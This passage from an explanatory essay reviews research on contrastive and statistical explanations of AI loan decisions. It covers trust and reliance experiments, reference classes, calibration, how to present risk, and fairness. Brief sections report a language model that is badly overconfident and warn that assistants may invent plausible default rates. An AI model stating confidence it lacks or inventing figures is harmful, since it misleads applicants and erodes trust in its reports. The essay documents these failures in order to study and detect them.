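Both differences are statistically significant and remain so after a correction for testing two machines. But contrastive explanations did not earn significantly more trust than no explanation. The group without explanations had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, higher than the full-explanation group for both machines, though not significantly. (The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which machine, but the medians are higher either way.) Full explanations may therefore have lowered trust, and contrastive ones may only have avoided lowering it.

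The results for belief are similar. After each scenario, participants said whether they believed that the machine had done what it should. They were more confident with contrastive explanations than with full ones in two of the six scenarios, and the first of these results remains significant after correction for six tests. In two other scenarios, people with full explanations were significantly less confident than people with none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can reduce confidence. He also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people followed a system's recommendation less often when it came with an explanation, perhaps because the explanation told them things they already knew.

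The evidence on trust is weaker because Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks. He had asked about trust in two ways, with a single question after each scenario and the longer scale after each set of three, and these people's two sets of answers disagreed too much. He wanted to remove careless responses, but some people may have answered inconsistently because they were unsure what to think of the machine, and their uncertainty could have depended on the explanation they saw.

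Buçinca and colleagues found that contrastive explanations did not increase trust compared with one-sided ones. They asked three questions about how connected people felt to the AI, covering trust, similar reasoning and willingness to work with it again. People gave similar answers whether they saw a one-sided explanation or a contrast with a predicted or random foil. The contrasts made people feel freer in their choices, about as free as those who had no AI, probably because they saw two options instead of one.

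In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could interact with counterfactuals reported substantially more trust and understanding than people who saw static explanations. The difference may be due more to interaction than to contrast, and it rests on self-reports from a moderate sample. Users in the study also often treated "understandable" decisions as "fair". A lender should be wary of this, because a refusal can be clear and still unfair.

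### Reliance

The last step of the argument is that people will rely on the system when they should. Buçinca and colleagues could test this because their AI was wrong in 4 of the 14 tasks. When it was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with one-sided explanations, 58% with a predicted foil, 54% with a random foil and 59% when the explanation criticised their earlier choice. None of the rates for contrastive explanations differed significantly from the rate for one-sided ones.

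Averaging across all four AI conditions gives a rough estimate of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Participants accepted about 73% of the 10 right suggestions and 57% of the 4 wrong ones, or about 7.3 right and 2.3 wrong suggestions per participant. False trust was therefore about 2.3 ÷ 9.6 = 24%. Accepting every suggestion would have given a false trust of 29%, so participants were only slightly selective.

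The study's design made it hard for contrastive explanations to reduce overreliance. Whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong and usually worse, so people who compared the two carefully would still have picked the AI's wrong suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues leave open whether a foil better than the AI's suggestion would reduce overreliance.

An explanation of why the user's own choice is wrong may also be especially persuasive. In earlier studies, people who decided before seeing a one-sided explanation followed wrong advice less often. Deciding first did not seem to help here, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanation was more convincing because it addressed the person's own choice and gave evidence against it.

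The danger is clearer in the second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which another 45 people used the insulin adviser and its advice was right in only two thirds of cases. They got feedback in 18 practice cases, so they could learn when the adviser went wrong, and then made 30 decisions with its advice in view. Both contrastive rules and contrastive examples made people follow the advice more often than those given no explanation, but neither led to significantly more correct decisions. The increase for rules depends on excluding one participant who rarely followed the advice, while the result for examples is much stronger.

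Röber and colleagues call their measure of reliance "demonstrated trust". In the final part of their experiment, participants saw the details of 30 houses and chose whether they or the AI should estimate each price. Better estimates improved their chances of winning a £50 gift card. When all the details were visible, people who had earlier seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. Point counterfactuals and importance scores made no significant difference. When three of the ten details were hidden, the groups with explanations did not differ from the group without.

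Choosing the AI was often sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it shows that people relied on the AI more, but not whether their reliance was more appropriate. The same explanation might have led people to choose a bad model just as often.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by what people measured and what they compared contrastive explanations with.

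| Outcome | Compared with another explanation | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | No general winner, though contrasts were the most popular for a refused loan | People mostly prefer to have some explanation |
| Understanding | Little sign of a gain | People are better at naming the decisive factor, but no better at predicting the system |
| Learning | A modest gain when the foil is a likely human choice | A larger gain |
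| Stated trust | Higher than for full explanations in one experiment, no higher than for one-sided ones in another | No clear gain |
| Appropriate reliance | No gain | People follow the system more, but are no better at telling good advice from bad |

The entry on preference for having an explanation comes from a small smart-home experiment by Trapp and colleagues, whose participants generally ranked "no explanation" last. Winikoff's participants trusted his machines at least as much without an explanation. Both results can hold, because people can want an explanation and still be less confident after getting it. A designer who compares two explanations should include a group that gets neither, because without that group Winikoff's result would have looked like a straightforward gain from contrastive explanation.

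The effect of **length** can also be mistaken for the effect of contrast, because a contrastive explanation often leaves things out. Winikoff's participants may have trusted the machines more because the text was shorter, and a short one-sided explanation might have worked equally well. But Chen and colleagues found that describing only the robot's critical moves lowered both understanding and trust, and Ahn and Alikhani's participants mostly favoured the longest list of causes.

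Brevity is a less likely reason for the learning gain. In the pilates example from Buçinca and colleagues, the contrastive and one-sided explanations are each about 70 words long, so they differ in content rather than length. The group with random foils saw the same contrastive layout but learned only 2 points more than the one-sided group, so the layout alone probably doesn't account for the whole 8-point gain.

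The value of a contrast also depends on the **number of possible outcomes**. The task in Buçinca and colleagues' study had seven possible exercises, so naming a likely wrong choice gave people new information. They expect contrast to be most valuable in such tasks and less so when there are only two options. In the loan case, the words "rather than approving it" add nothing for the applicant, who already knows that the alternative to refusal is approval. The useful part is the limit of 35%, which a one-sided explanation could also include. In the house-price task, there are endless possible prices, and perhaps no participant was wondering about the researchers' foil, a price €50,000 lower.

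Most of these experiments also used invented situations. Participants imagined being refused a loan, having diabetes or watching a robot make pancakes, and usually had nothing to lose if they trusted the wrong system. Ahn and Alikhani argue that their scenarios involved the vulnerability that trust requires because the outcomes were uncertain, but only the character in the story was at risk, and the researchers had told participants that the AI was reliable and accurate. Reading that a stranger was refused a loan is also unlikely to cause the surprise and disappointment that make a real applicant ask why.

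A bank could run a better test on its own customers. It could tell one group of refused applicants, "Your debt payments take 40% of your income", and tell a second group, "Your debt payments take 40% of your income, and the limit for this loan is 35%", using each person's own figures. The two messages differ mainly in the contrast. The bank could then count how many people in each group found a real error in their files, disputed a correct decision or reapplied successfully. Comparing these results with those of a third group, told only the decision and how to ask for the reasons, would show whether either message helped.

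## Building a statistical explanation

A refused applicant who learns that the limit is 35% may ask why the bank has that limit. The answer has to draw on what happened to earlier borrowers, so it will probably contain statistics. But even an accurate, recent figure about people very like her can fail to explain the limit.

### When a statistic explains

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, distinguished three types of scientific explanation. One of them, the inductive-statistical type, covers single events that no law makes certain. In his example, John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and soon recovers. Almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin, and for Hempel this explains Jones's recovery because it gave good reason to expect it. The more probable the outcome, the better the explanation. On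 this account, penicillin could not explain Jones's recovery if fewer than half of patients recovered after taking it, a drawback that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out.

In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) used another example to show that a high probability is not enough to explain an outcome. Jones has a cold, takes vitamin C and recovers within a week, like almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold. This fits Hempel's model, but colds tend to clear up within a week anyway, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. A lender would make the same mistake if it told a customer, "We approved you because you applied on a Tuesday, and 92% of Tuesday's applicants repay", when 92% of all its borrowers repay.

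Salmon's remedy is statistical relevance. Within a class A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B only if it changes the probability of B:

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)

A full explanation has three parts: the rate of the outcome in the whole class, its rate in each group that the relevant factors divide the class into, and the group this person belongs to. The outcome can be improbable in that group. If 20% of borrowers with high debts default, Salmon's model can explain one of those defaults, but Hempel's can't. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same figures also explain why another borrower with high debts repaid.

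A factor can be statistically relevant to an event without causing it. For example, a falling barometer indicates that a storm is more likely but does not cause the storm. Salmon's test can exclude the barometer, because its reading does not help predict the storm once one knows the air pressure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of relevance. High debts may leave people short of money, which makes them default. Or a shortage of money may lead people both to borrow and to default. In both cases, debts help predict default only if one does not already know who is short of money. Yet paying off debts would prevent defaults only in the first case. Salmon later gave up the purely statistical account for one that traces causal processes.

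Miller's condition that a statistic needs a cause behind it therefore has good support in philosophy. *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession* (Binns, 2018) adds that, even when the cause is known, a pattern across a population does not explain what any one person does.

### The repayment table

The worked example uses a third invented lender, so its figures differ from those of the first applicant's bank. The lender has refused a woman with high debts who has spent 12 years in the same job. Its records cover 1,000 past borrowers, and "defaulted" means a borrower stopped repaying within three years.

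| | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Other borrowers | 800 | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8% |

Debts pass Salmon's test, since 20% differs from 8%. The lender can describe the difference in at least three ways, all of them true:

- "Borrowers with high debts are four times as likely to default" (20 ÷ 5).
- "Their default rate is 15 percentage points higher" (20 − 5).
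- "40 in 200 borrowers with high debts defaulted."

The first would be equally true if the rates were 0.4% and 0.1%, when hardly anyone defaults. The second would also fit rates of 80% and 65%. The third gives the risk and the size of the group but no comparison, so the applicant can't tell whether debts matter. Naming the comparison group also helps, because the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 if the lender compares her group with all borrowers rather than only those outside it.

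Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how readers interpret a relative risk given without absolute figures. The BBC's website published two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One reported that eating more mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, the other that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. The analysis included 1,093 readers. Those who saw only "50%" had to estimate the two risks, and their median estimates were close, at 17 and 9 in 100. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with a typical error of 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute figures only had to recall them, and typically made no error.

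The comparison is somewhat unfair, because recalling a number is easier than working one out, but a reader who has only the ratio does have to work it out. Readers also found the version with absolute figures no harder to understand and no less interesting. The applicant should therefore get both rates: "Of every 100 borrowers with high debts, 20 defaulted, compared with 5 of every 100 other borrowers."

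### Four figures that answer different questions

An AI system can give at least four kinds of figure, which are easy to confuse because they can all be written as percentages.

| Figure | Question it answers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in a group | "What happens to people like me?" | "Of 200 borrowers with high debts, 40 defaulted." |
| Comparison between groups | "Do my debts make a difference?" | "20 in 100 with high debts defaulted, and 5 in 100 of the others." |
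| Past accuracy | "How often is the system right?" | "The system's predictions were right for 800 of 1,000 borrowers." |
| Confidence in this answer | "How sure is the system about me?" | "The system puts the chance that you would default at 20%." |

The two group figures describe borrowers, while accuracy and confidence describe the system. An applicant who asks why they were refused and hears only that the system is usually right may have a reason to accept the decision, but still doesn't know why it was made.

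Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable a particular answer is. Suppose the lender's system predicts default for everyone with high debts and repayment for everyone else. It is correct for 40 people in the first group and 760 in the second, or 80% overall. But its predictions of repayment are correct 95% of the time, and its predictions of default only 20% of the time. A system that predicted repayment for everyone would be correct 92% of the time but would identify no defaulters.

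### Calibration

Stated confidence is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, includes two measures of how far a system falls short:

Calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Expected calibration error = sum over confidence bands of (share of answers in the band × size of the difference between average confidence and share right in the band)

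A positive gap means overconfidence. The gap can be zero even for a badly calibrated system, because overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others. The second measure ignores the direction of each error, so errors in different bands don't cancel out, but the result depends on how the designer chooses the bands.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit of how well AI agents answer questions, shows what poor calibration looks like. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol in one of two test conditions:

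| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| 80–89% | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| 60–79% | 2 | 75.0% | 0% |

With these bands, the expected calibration error is (118 × 17.0 + 3 × 52.7 + 2 × 75.0) ÷ 123, or about 19 percentage points. The model's confidence was also at least 90% for nearly every answer, so it hardly helped users find the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident in the other. Both models now have successors, so a designer has to measure the current model's calibration.

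An overall score can also hide a model's error at the confidence level users see most. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 both had an average error of 0.12 on a proof task. Near maximum confidence, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini-3.1's was still 0.12.

A lender can run the same check on its own predictions. About 20 in 100 of the borrowers given a 20% risk should have defaulted. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. If 80 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, a system that gave every borrower a risk of 8% would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would not separate higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones.

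### Choosing the reference class

The applicant has been in her job for 12 years. The lender's records contain 50 borrowers with high debts and long employment, of whom 5 (10%) defaulted. Of the other 150 borrowers with high debts, 35 (23%) defaulted. Suppose also that, of all 300 borrowers with long employment, 12 (4%) defaulted. The applicant belongs to all of these groups except the 150, so her risk is 8%, 20%, 10% or 4%, depending on which group is used.

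This is the reference-class problem. The records contain rates only for groups, and each person belongs to many groups. The choice of group also favours one side, because the refusal looks prudent if the rate is 20% and harsh if it is 10%. If the system never considered employment, it based the refusal on the 20% rate, and her best argument against the refusal is the 10% rate.

Salmon discusses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases, which makes the figure less reliable. Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class instead, where "homogeneous" means that no further factor would divide it into groups with different rates. An estimate of whether a man will live another ten years should take into account his age, his job as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer, but not his eye colour,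 because dividing a class by a factor that doesn't affect the rate only leaves fewer cases to estimate from.

In practice, nobody knows whether a class is homogeneous, and small groups make it hard to judge. With 5 defaults in 50, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 21%. For 40 in 200, it runs from about 15% to 26%. If long employment made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 10% and 23% would turn up by chance roughly one time in twenty, so the lender has only weak evidence that employment matters.

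The records also cover only people who got loans, and narrowing the class cannot fix that gap. Binns gives the example of low-scoring applicants who received loans anyway, for whom data may not exist. The 200 borrowers with high debts may have had other strengths that persuaded the lender to accept them, so the people it refused might have defaulted at a rate above 20%.

These considerations suggest five rules for choosing a class:

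1. Define the outcome and the period before looking at any rates.
2. Select people by facts known at the time of the decision, never by how their loans turned out.
3. Divide the class only by factors that change the rate, and preferably by ones that could plausibly cause the outcome.
4. Set a minimum group size in advance, so that nobody can pick whichever class best defends the decision.
5. If two defensible classes would leave the user with different impressions, report both.

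The explanation should then state the class, its size, the period and any important omission. For this applicant, it might read: "Of 200 past borrowers with high debts, 40 defaulted within three years. Among the 50 who had also been in their jobs as long as you, 5 defaulted, but that group is too small for a reliable figure. We don't know how the people we refused would have done."

### Presenting the figure

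Most of the evidence on how to present probabilities comes from medicine, where patients have to understand risks before they choose a treatment. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) draws on 1,119 findings from 316 papers. It reports strong evidence for using pictures that show the part within the whole and for keeping denominators the same, and strong evidence against using probability words, "1 in X" figures and relative risks. It concludes that no format is best for every purpose.

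**Percentages or counts.** *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), an article on telling patients about their risk of broken bones, favours counts, stating that people consistently find "X out of 100 people like you" easier to understand than a percentage. The evidence for single risks is less consistent. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) report one study in which people were better at identifying percentages, others in which recall was the same for both formats, and two that contradict each other. For a single risk, either format will probably do.

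A missing reference class matters more. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, criticises "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whom the figure covers. "Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" specifies the group and the period.

Counts have a clearer advantage when people have to calculate. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people work out differences more easily from rates such as "12 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in X". The applicant can subtract 5 in 100 from 20 in 100 more easily than 1 in 20 from 1 in 5.

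The best-known advantage of counts concerns problems that combine several probabilities. Suppose the lender reports that 8% of borrowers default, that 50% of those who default have high debts, and that 17.4% of those who repay do too. To find the risk for someone with high debts, the applicant would need Bayes' theorem:

(0.08 × 0.50) ÷ (0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × 0.174) = 20%

The problem is simpler in natural frequencies, which are counts that all come from the same set of people. Of 1,000 borrowers, 80 defaulted, and 40 of those had high debts. Of the 920 who repaid, 160 had high debts. The share of borrowers with high debts who defaulted is therefore 40 ÷ (40 + 160), or 20%.

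Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which this change of format raised correct answers from about 4% to 24%, so about three quarters of people still failed. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then got confused. Training and pictures help, but it is easier for an assistant to do the calculation and report "40 in 200".

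**Icon arrays.** An icon array for this applicant would show 100 figures, 20 of them shaded. It also shows the 80 who repaid, so readers are less likely to ignore the denominator. Ancker and colleagues found that people remember the risk better when the icons are human figures rather than blocks. In the three experiments of *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, icons led to more accurate estimates than counts in text. But readers' existing beliefs also influenced their estimates more with icons than with text, so a picture may help less when the number contradicts what someone already thinks.

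**Intervals.** There is little evidence on how to show that a figure is uncertain. Of the 218 findings in Ancker and colleagues' review, only five compared ways to do this, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues call for more research. Until that research is done, the lender can give the range in the same format as the risk ("between about 4 and 21 in 100") and say that the group was small.

Words like "unlikely" and "possible" seem friendlier than numbers, but people disagree about what they mean. Some people take "possible" to mean a probability near zero, others near 50%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probabilities eleven such expressions stand for. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but on average took "possible" to mean about 51%, compared with a human average of 37%. They also gave higher numbers than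 people to "unlikely" and "improbable". An assistant that turns a 50% risk into "it's possible that you would default" may therefore leave some readers thinking there is almost no risk.

Words alone can also lead people to overestimate a risk. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who got only words overestimated the risks compared with people who got words and numbers, especially when the risks were low. If the assistant describes a probability in words, it should put the number beside them.

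### How a statistical explanation goes wrong

A well-presented figure can still lead people to a false conclusion, most often because they read a correlation as a cause. From "borrowers with high debts default more often", it is easy to conclude that paying off debts makes someone a safer borrower, which is false if a shortage of money causes both the debts and the defaults. Advice or a "because" that rests only on a difference between groups is a warning sign. To justify it, the lender needs other evidence, such as what happened to borrowers whose debts fell for reasons unrelated to their finances.

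People also ignore base rates, the overall frequency of an outcome. "Half of the people who defaulted had high debts" is true (40 of 80), but a reader may conclude that half of the people with high debts default. Only 20% do, because most borrowers repay whatever their level of debt. A designer can catch this error by checking that the denominator is people like the user rather than people who had the outcome.

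A trend can even reverse when groups are merged, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose some of the 1,000 borrowers took budgeting advice before they got their loans. These are the numbers who defaulted:

| | Took advice | Did not take advice |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 27 of 150 (18%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Other borrowers | 3 of 100 (3%) | 37 of 700 (5%) |
| All | 30 of 250 (12%) | 50 of 750 (7%) |

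Overall, people who took advice defaulted more often, but within each debt group they defaulted less often. The merged figures mislead because 60% of those who took advice had high debts, compared with 7% of those who did not. A large difference in the make-up of two groups is a sign that merged figures may mislead. Splitting the figures by debt is right here because the debts came before the advice. If the advice had changed people's debts, splitting them this way would hide part of its effect.

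False precision is easier to spot. The lender's software might report a risk of 10.27% based on a group in which one more default would raise the rate from 10% to 12%. The extra digits are unjustified and useless to the reader. Ancker and colleagues describe a large study in which people remembered cancer risks best as whole numbers, and recall fell with each added decimal place up to the third.

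Finally, a language model can invent the figure. An assistant with no access to the lender's records may still produce a plausible default rate. Signs of this include a rate given without counts, a rate that changes when the user asks again, and impossible arithmetic, such as 23% of 50 borrowers, which would be 11.5 people. As with contrastive explanations, it is safest to leave only the wording to the model. The check must confirm both that each number appears in the table and that it is matched with the right reference class. For example, "10% of borrowers with high debts defaulted" contains a real figure, but that figure applies to the 50 with long employment.

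## What statistical explanations do to belief and trust

A statistic can convince people even if Miller is right that they find it unsatisfying without a cause. A loan applicant who hears that 40 of 200 borrowers with high debts defaulted may want a better reason but still decide that the lender was right to refuse her. Or she may believe the figure but still think the refusal was unjustified.

### Statistics and stories

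Persuasion researchers have long compared statistical evidence, which summarises many cases in numbers, with narrative evidence, which tells the story of one. A lender could warn an applicant that "40 of 200 borrowers with high debts defaulted", or that "one customer with debts like yours had to sell his car after eight months to keep up his payments". If numbers had little effect on people, the story should persuade them much more than the statistic.

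Allen et al. pooled 15 investigations and found statistics slightly more persuasive than stories (r = 0.101). Here r is a correlation, where 0 means no difference and a positive value favours statistics. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.051 to 0.139. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, an r of 0.044 means statistics persuade about 52% and stories about 48%.

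Results also vary widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from −0.307 to 0.385. On the same scale, statistics might persuade 35% of readers and a story 65% in one study, while in another statistics might persuade 69% and a story 31%. So a designer can't count on either form being more persuasive.

These figures describe the difference between two messages, so a small figure does not mean that either message is weak. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 choices between versions of a message, and the amount of evidence was one of only two whose prediction interval excluded zero. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive (r = 0.225). Adding a relevant fact to an explanation may therefore change more minds than replacing a statistic with a story.

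The answer may also depend on what researchers measure. In health communication, the meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs and attitudes, like statistics, mainly involve thinking, while intentions, like stories, involve more feeling. On that view, a statistic would help an applicant judge whether the refusal was reasonable, but a story would be more likely to get her to pay off her debts.

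A newer meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), supports only part of this. It also found that stories strengthened intentions. But stories changed beliefs too, by making people think the risks were greater, while statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions. Statistics affected attitudes more when they were about the reader's own area, which suggests that a figure for local borrowers might be more convincing than a national one.

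Stories can also lead people to discount statistics. In the experiments in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, people read about the success rate of vitamin B-12 injections. Those who also read about a patient for whom the injections had failed were more likely to discount the statistics, while a success story made no difference. Similarly, an applicant who has heard about a colleague's unfair refusal may discount the lender's figures. Speakers also seem warmer when they use stories and more competent when they use numbers, according to *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*.

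In this research, statistics persuade people about as well as stories do, which counts against the idea that numbers have little effect on people. It doesn't refute Miller, because he compared statistics with causes, and a story about one borrower may contain no cause. The messages studied also try to change people's views or habits, whereas a refused applicant wants an explanation of a decision already made.

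### Accepting a probability without acting on it

Research on mock trials shows a different weakness of statistics. In a common scenario, a bus causes an accident on a street where the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was. In another scenario, Blue Bus and a second company run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the bus belonged to Blue Bus. In both scenarios, the probability that Blue Bus is responsible is 80%.

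*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) describes a 1992 finding by the psychologist Gary Wells that mock jurors distinguish between an 80% chance that the defendant did it and 80% reliable evidence that the defendant did it. They give similar probabilities in the two cases but are much less willing to find against the defendant in the first, so the statistic changes what they believe without changing their verdict.

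Wells proposed that evidence affects verdicts only if it depends on what happened. Blue would run 80% of the buses whether or not one of them caused the accident, but the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to the other company. Another possible explanation is that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. They can easily imagine that the bus was one of the other 20%, but to doubt the witness, they have to imagine that the witness made a mistake.

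Courts have also been reluctant to rely on statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a bus company's liability could not rest on mathematical chances alone. The philosopher Lewis Ross points out that this is puzzling because civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the statistic meets that standard by design. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction.

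Arithmetic supports that argument. If 100 such accidents came to court, always holding Blue liable would be right 80 times, and never holding it liable would be right only 20 times. But if Blue were always held liable, it would pay for all 100 accidents, including the 20 it did not cause, and its competitor would pay for none. People who object to the statistic may care about that unfairness as well as the number of errors.

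The refused applicant can make the same objection. She can accept that 20% of borrowers with high debts default and still ask what that has to do with her, since the rate is 20% whether or not she would repay. A missed payment in her own file would be harder to dismiss. A lender that relies on a group statistic should therefore expect some applicants to believe it and still dispute the refusal.

The comparison with a trial has limits. Jurors decide who is to blame for a past event, while a lender predicts a future one that no witness can have seen. An applicant may also accept that a lender can refuse her a loan because of a 20% risk of default, although no court would find against someone on a 20% probability.

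### Ratings by similar users

The earliest well-known evidence from AI systems concerns film recommendations. *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker and colleagues, 2000) compared 21 ways of explaining a recommendation. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) reports that people in that study were most willing to see a film when the explanation was a bar chart of similar users' ratings, with one bar each for good, OK and bad. This is a statistical explanation whose reference class is people with similar tastes. The chart gives no reason why those people liked the film, but it was more persuasive than explanations that named a favourite actor.

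Tintarev and Masthoff note that this result is weaker because the ratings in the dataset were mostly positive. The chart would usually have shown a tall bar for "good", and any display of good news might have done well.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) then asked whether such charts helped people choose, this time with books. People rated a book after seeing only the explanation and rated it again after learning more about it:

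Error = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

Someone who expects to give a book 6 out of 7 and ends up giving it 4 has an error of +2. The bar chart was good at getting people interested in the books, but it made them overestimate how much they would like them.

Tintarev and Masthoff's own experiment suggests that this overrating is not inevitable. They chose films at random, so their explanations could be discouraging as well as encouraging. One group learned only whether a film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 100. The other two groups learned the film's genre and one other feature, which was sometimes the average rating from other users. In all three groups, people underrated films more often than they overrated them, and they tended to give lower ratings when the explanation mentioned the average rating.

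The groups had only 14 to 17 people each, and participants read reviews on Amazon instead of watching the films. Tintarev and Masthoff had found that Amazon's reviewers tend to be positive, so the reviews may have raised the second ratings and made the first ones look too low.

### Group statistics and fairness

People have more to lose from a refused loan than from a dull film, and they may care whether a decision is fair as well as correct. Binns and colleagues studied this with invented, unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Each group statistic they used gave the outcome for people who shared one characteristic with the person affected. For example, a driver who did not qualify for the cheapest insurance was told that 29% of female drivers and 26% of regular night drivers had qualified.

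In the first study, 19 people thought aloud as they read the cases. Many objected to judging a person by statistics at all. One complained that a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage", and another saw "random stats, not reasons for why you'd make a decision", which is close to Miller's argument. A third couldn't see how anyone was supposed to use the information that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen. But other participants objected only to how the statistics were used, for example without a sample size, and one thought a system could be "statistically fair" if its inferences were accurate.

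The second study tested whether such reactions affect ratings. Each of 325 online participants saw 12 cases with one style of explanation or with none. The styles were group statistics, counterfactuals, a similar past case, and a list of factors and their influence. Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style made little difference to the ratings. The tests Binns and colleagues report compare the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether group statistics seemed fairer than no explanation.

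In the third study, 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, who had been turned down by four different lenders or insurers. This time the style made a difference, and the similar past case did worst, consistently worse than the counterfactual. Binns and colleagues report no such consistent gap between the counterfactual and the group statistics. As with the preference rankings described earlier, people may notice an explanation's weaknesses mainly when they can compare it with another.

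These were also weak statistical explanations. The driver did not learn how many drivers qualified overall, so she couldn't tell whether driving at night made any difference. Each figure covered a single characteristic, and one of those characteristics was her sex, which many people would consider unfair to use whatever the numbers. Figures with a comparison group might have worked better.

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four explanation styles, but its explanations came from a real model that predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. Its group statistics did compare groups, showing that 58% of defendants aged 18 to 29 had reoffended, against 49% of those in their thirties. The 160 participants, recruited online, each rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six, the model would have predicted differently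 if the defendant had been of another race.

With this design, researchers can check whether people's fairness ratings were justified. Participants rated the two race-dependent predictions as less fair than the other four, and the gap was largest with counterfactuals. They could read in a counterfactual that the system would have made a different prediction for a white defendant. The group statistics included reoffending rates for each race, but participants couldn't tell from these whether race had decided the case.

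The evidence for this advantage over group statistics is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The advantage also depended on people's views, since a third of participants did not consider it unfair to use race, and the counterfactual did not alarm them. Still, the result gives designers a reason not to treat a high fairness rating as a success, because an explanation that makes every decision look equally fair also makes the unfair ones harder to notice.

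Another of Dodge and colleagues' explanation styles, which they call "case-based", often contained a statistic. One defendant's explanation was that the data included 10 people identical to her on every feature, of whom 6 had reoffended. This is a statistical explanation with the narrowest possible reference class. People tended to rate this style as less fair than the broader group statistics (p = 0.08), although it describes people much more like the defendant.

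One likely reason is that the narrow figure lets readers see that the prediction rests on 10 people and that 4 of them did not reoffend. If so, a lender that reports the most relevant group may get lower ratings for it, especially when the decision was close.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is also a percentage, but it describes how confident the system is in its answer. Early studies of showing confidence to users had discouraging results. Tintarev and Masthoff report that in a study by Herlocker and colleagues, confidence displays had no significant effect on people's willingness to see a film. In another study, by McNee and colleagues, experienced users of a film website became less satisfied with the site after seeing such displays, even though they valued the displays more than new users did. Tintarev and Masthoff also discussed a confidence display with 23 people in focus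 groups. Many did not know what to do with the score, or thought the system should make no prediction if it wasn't confident.

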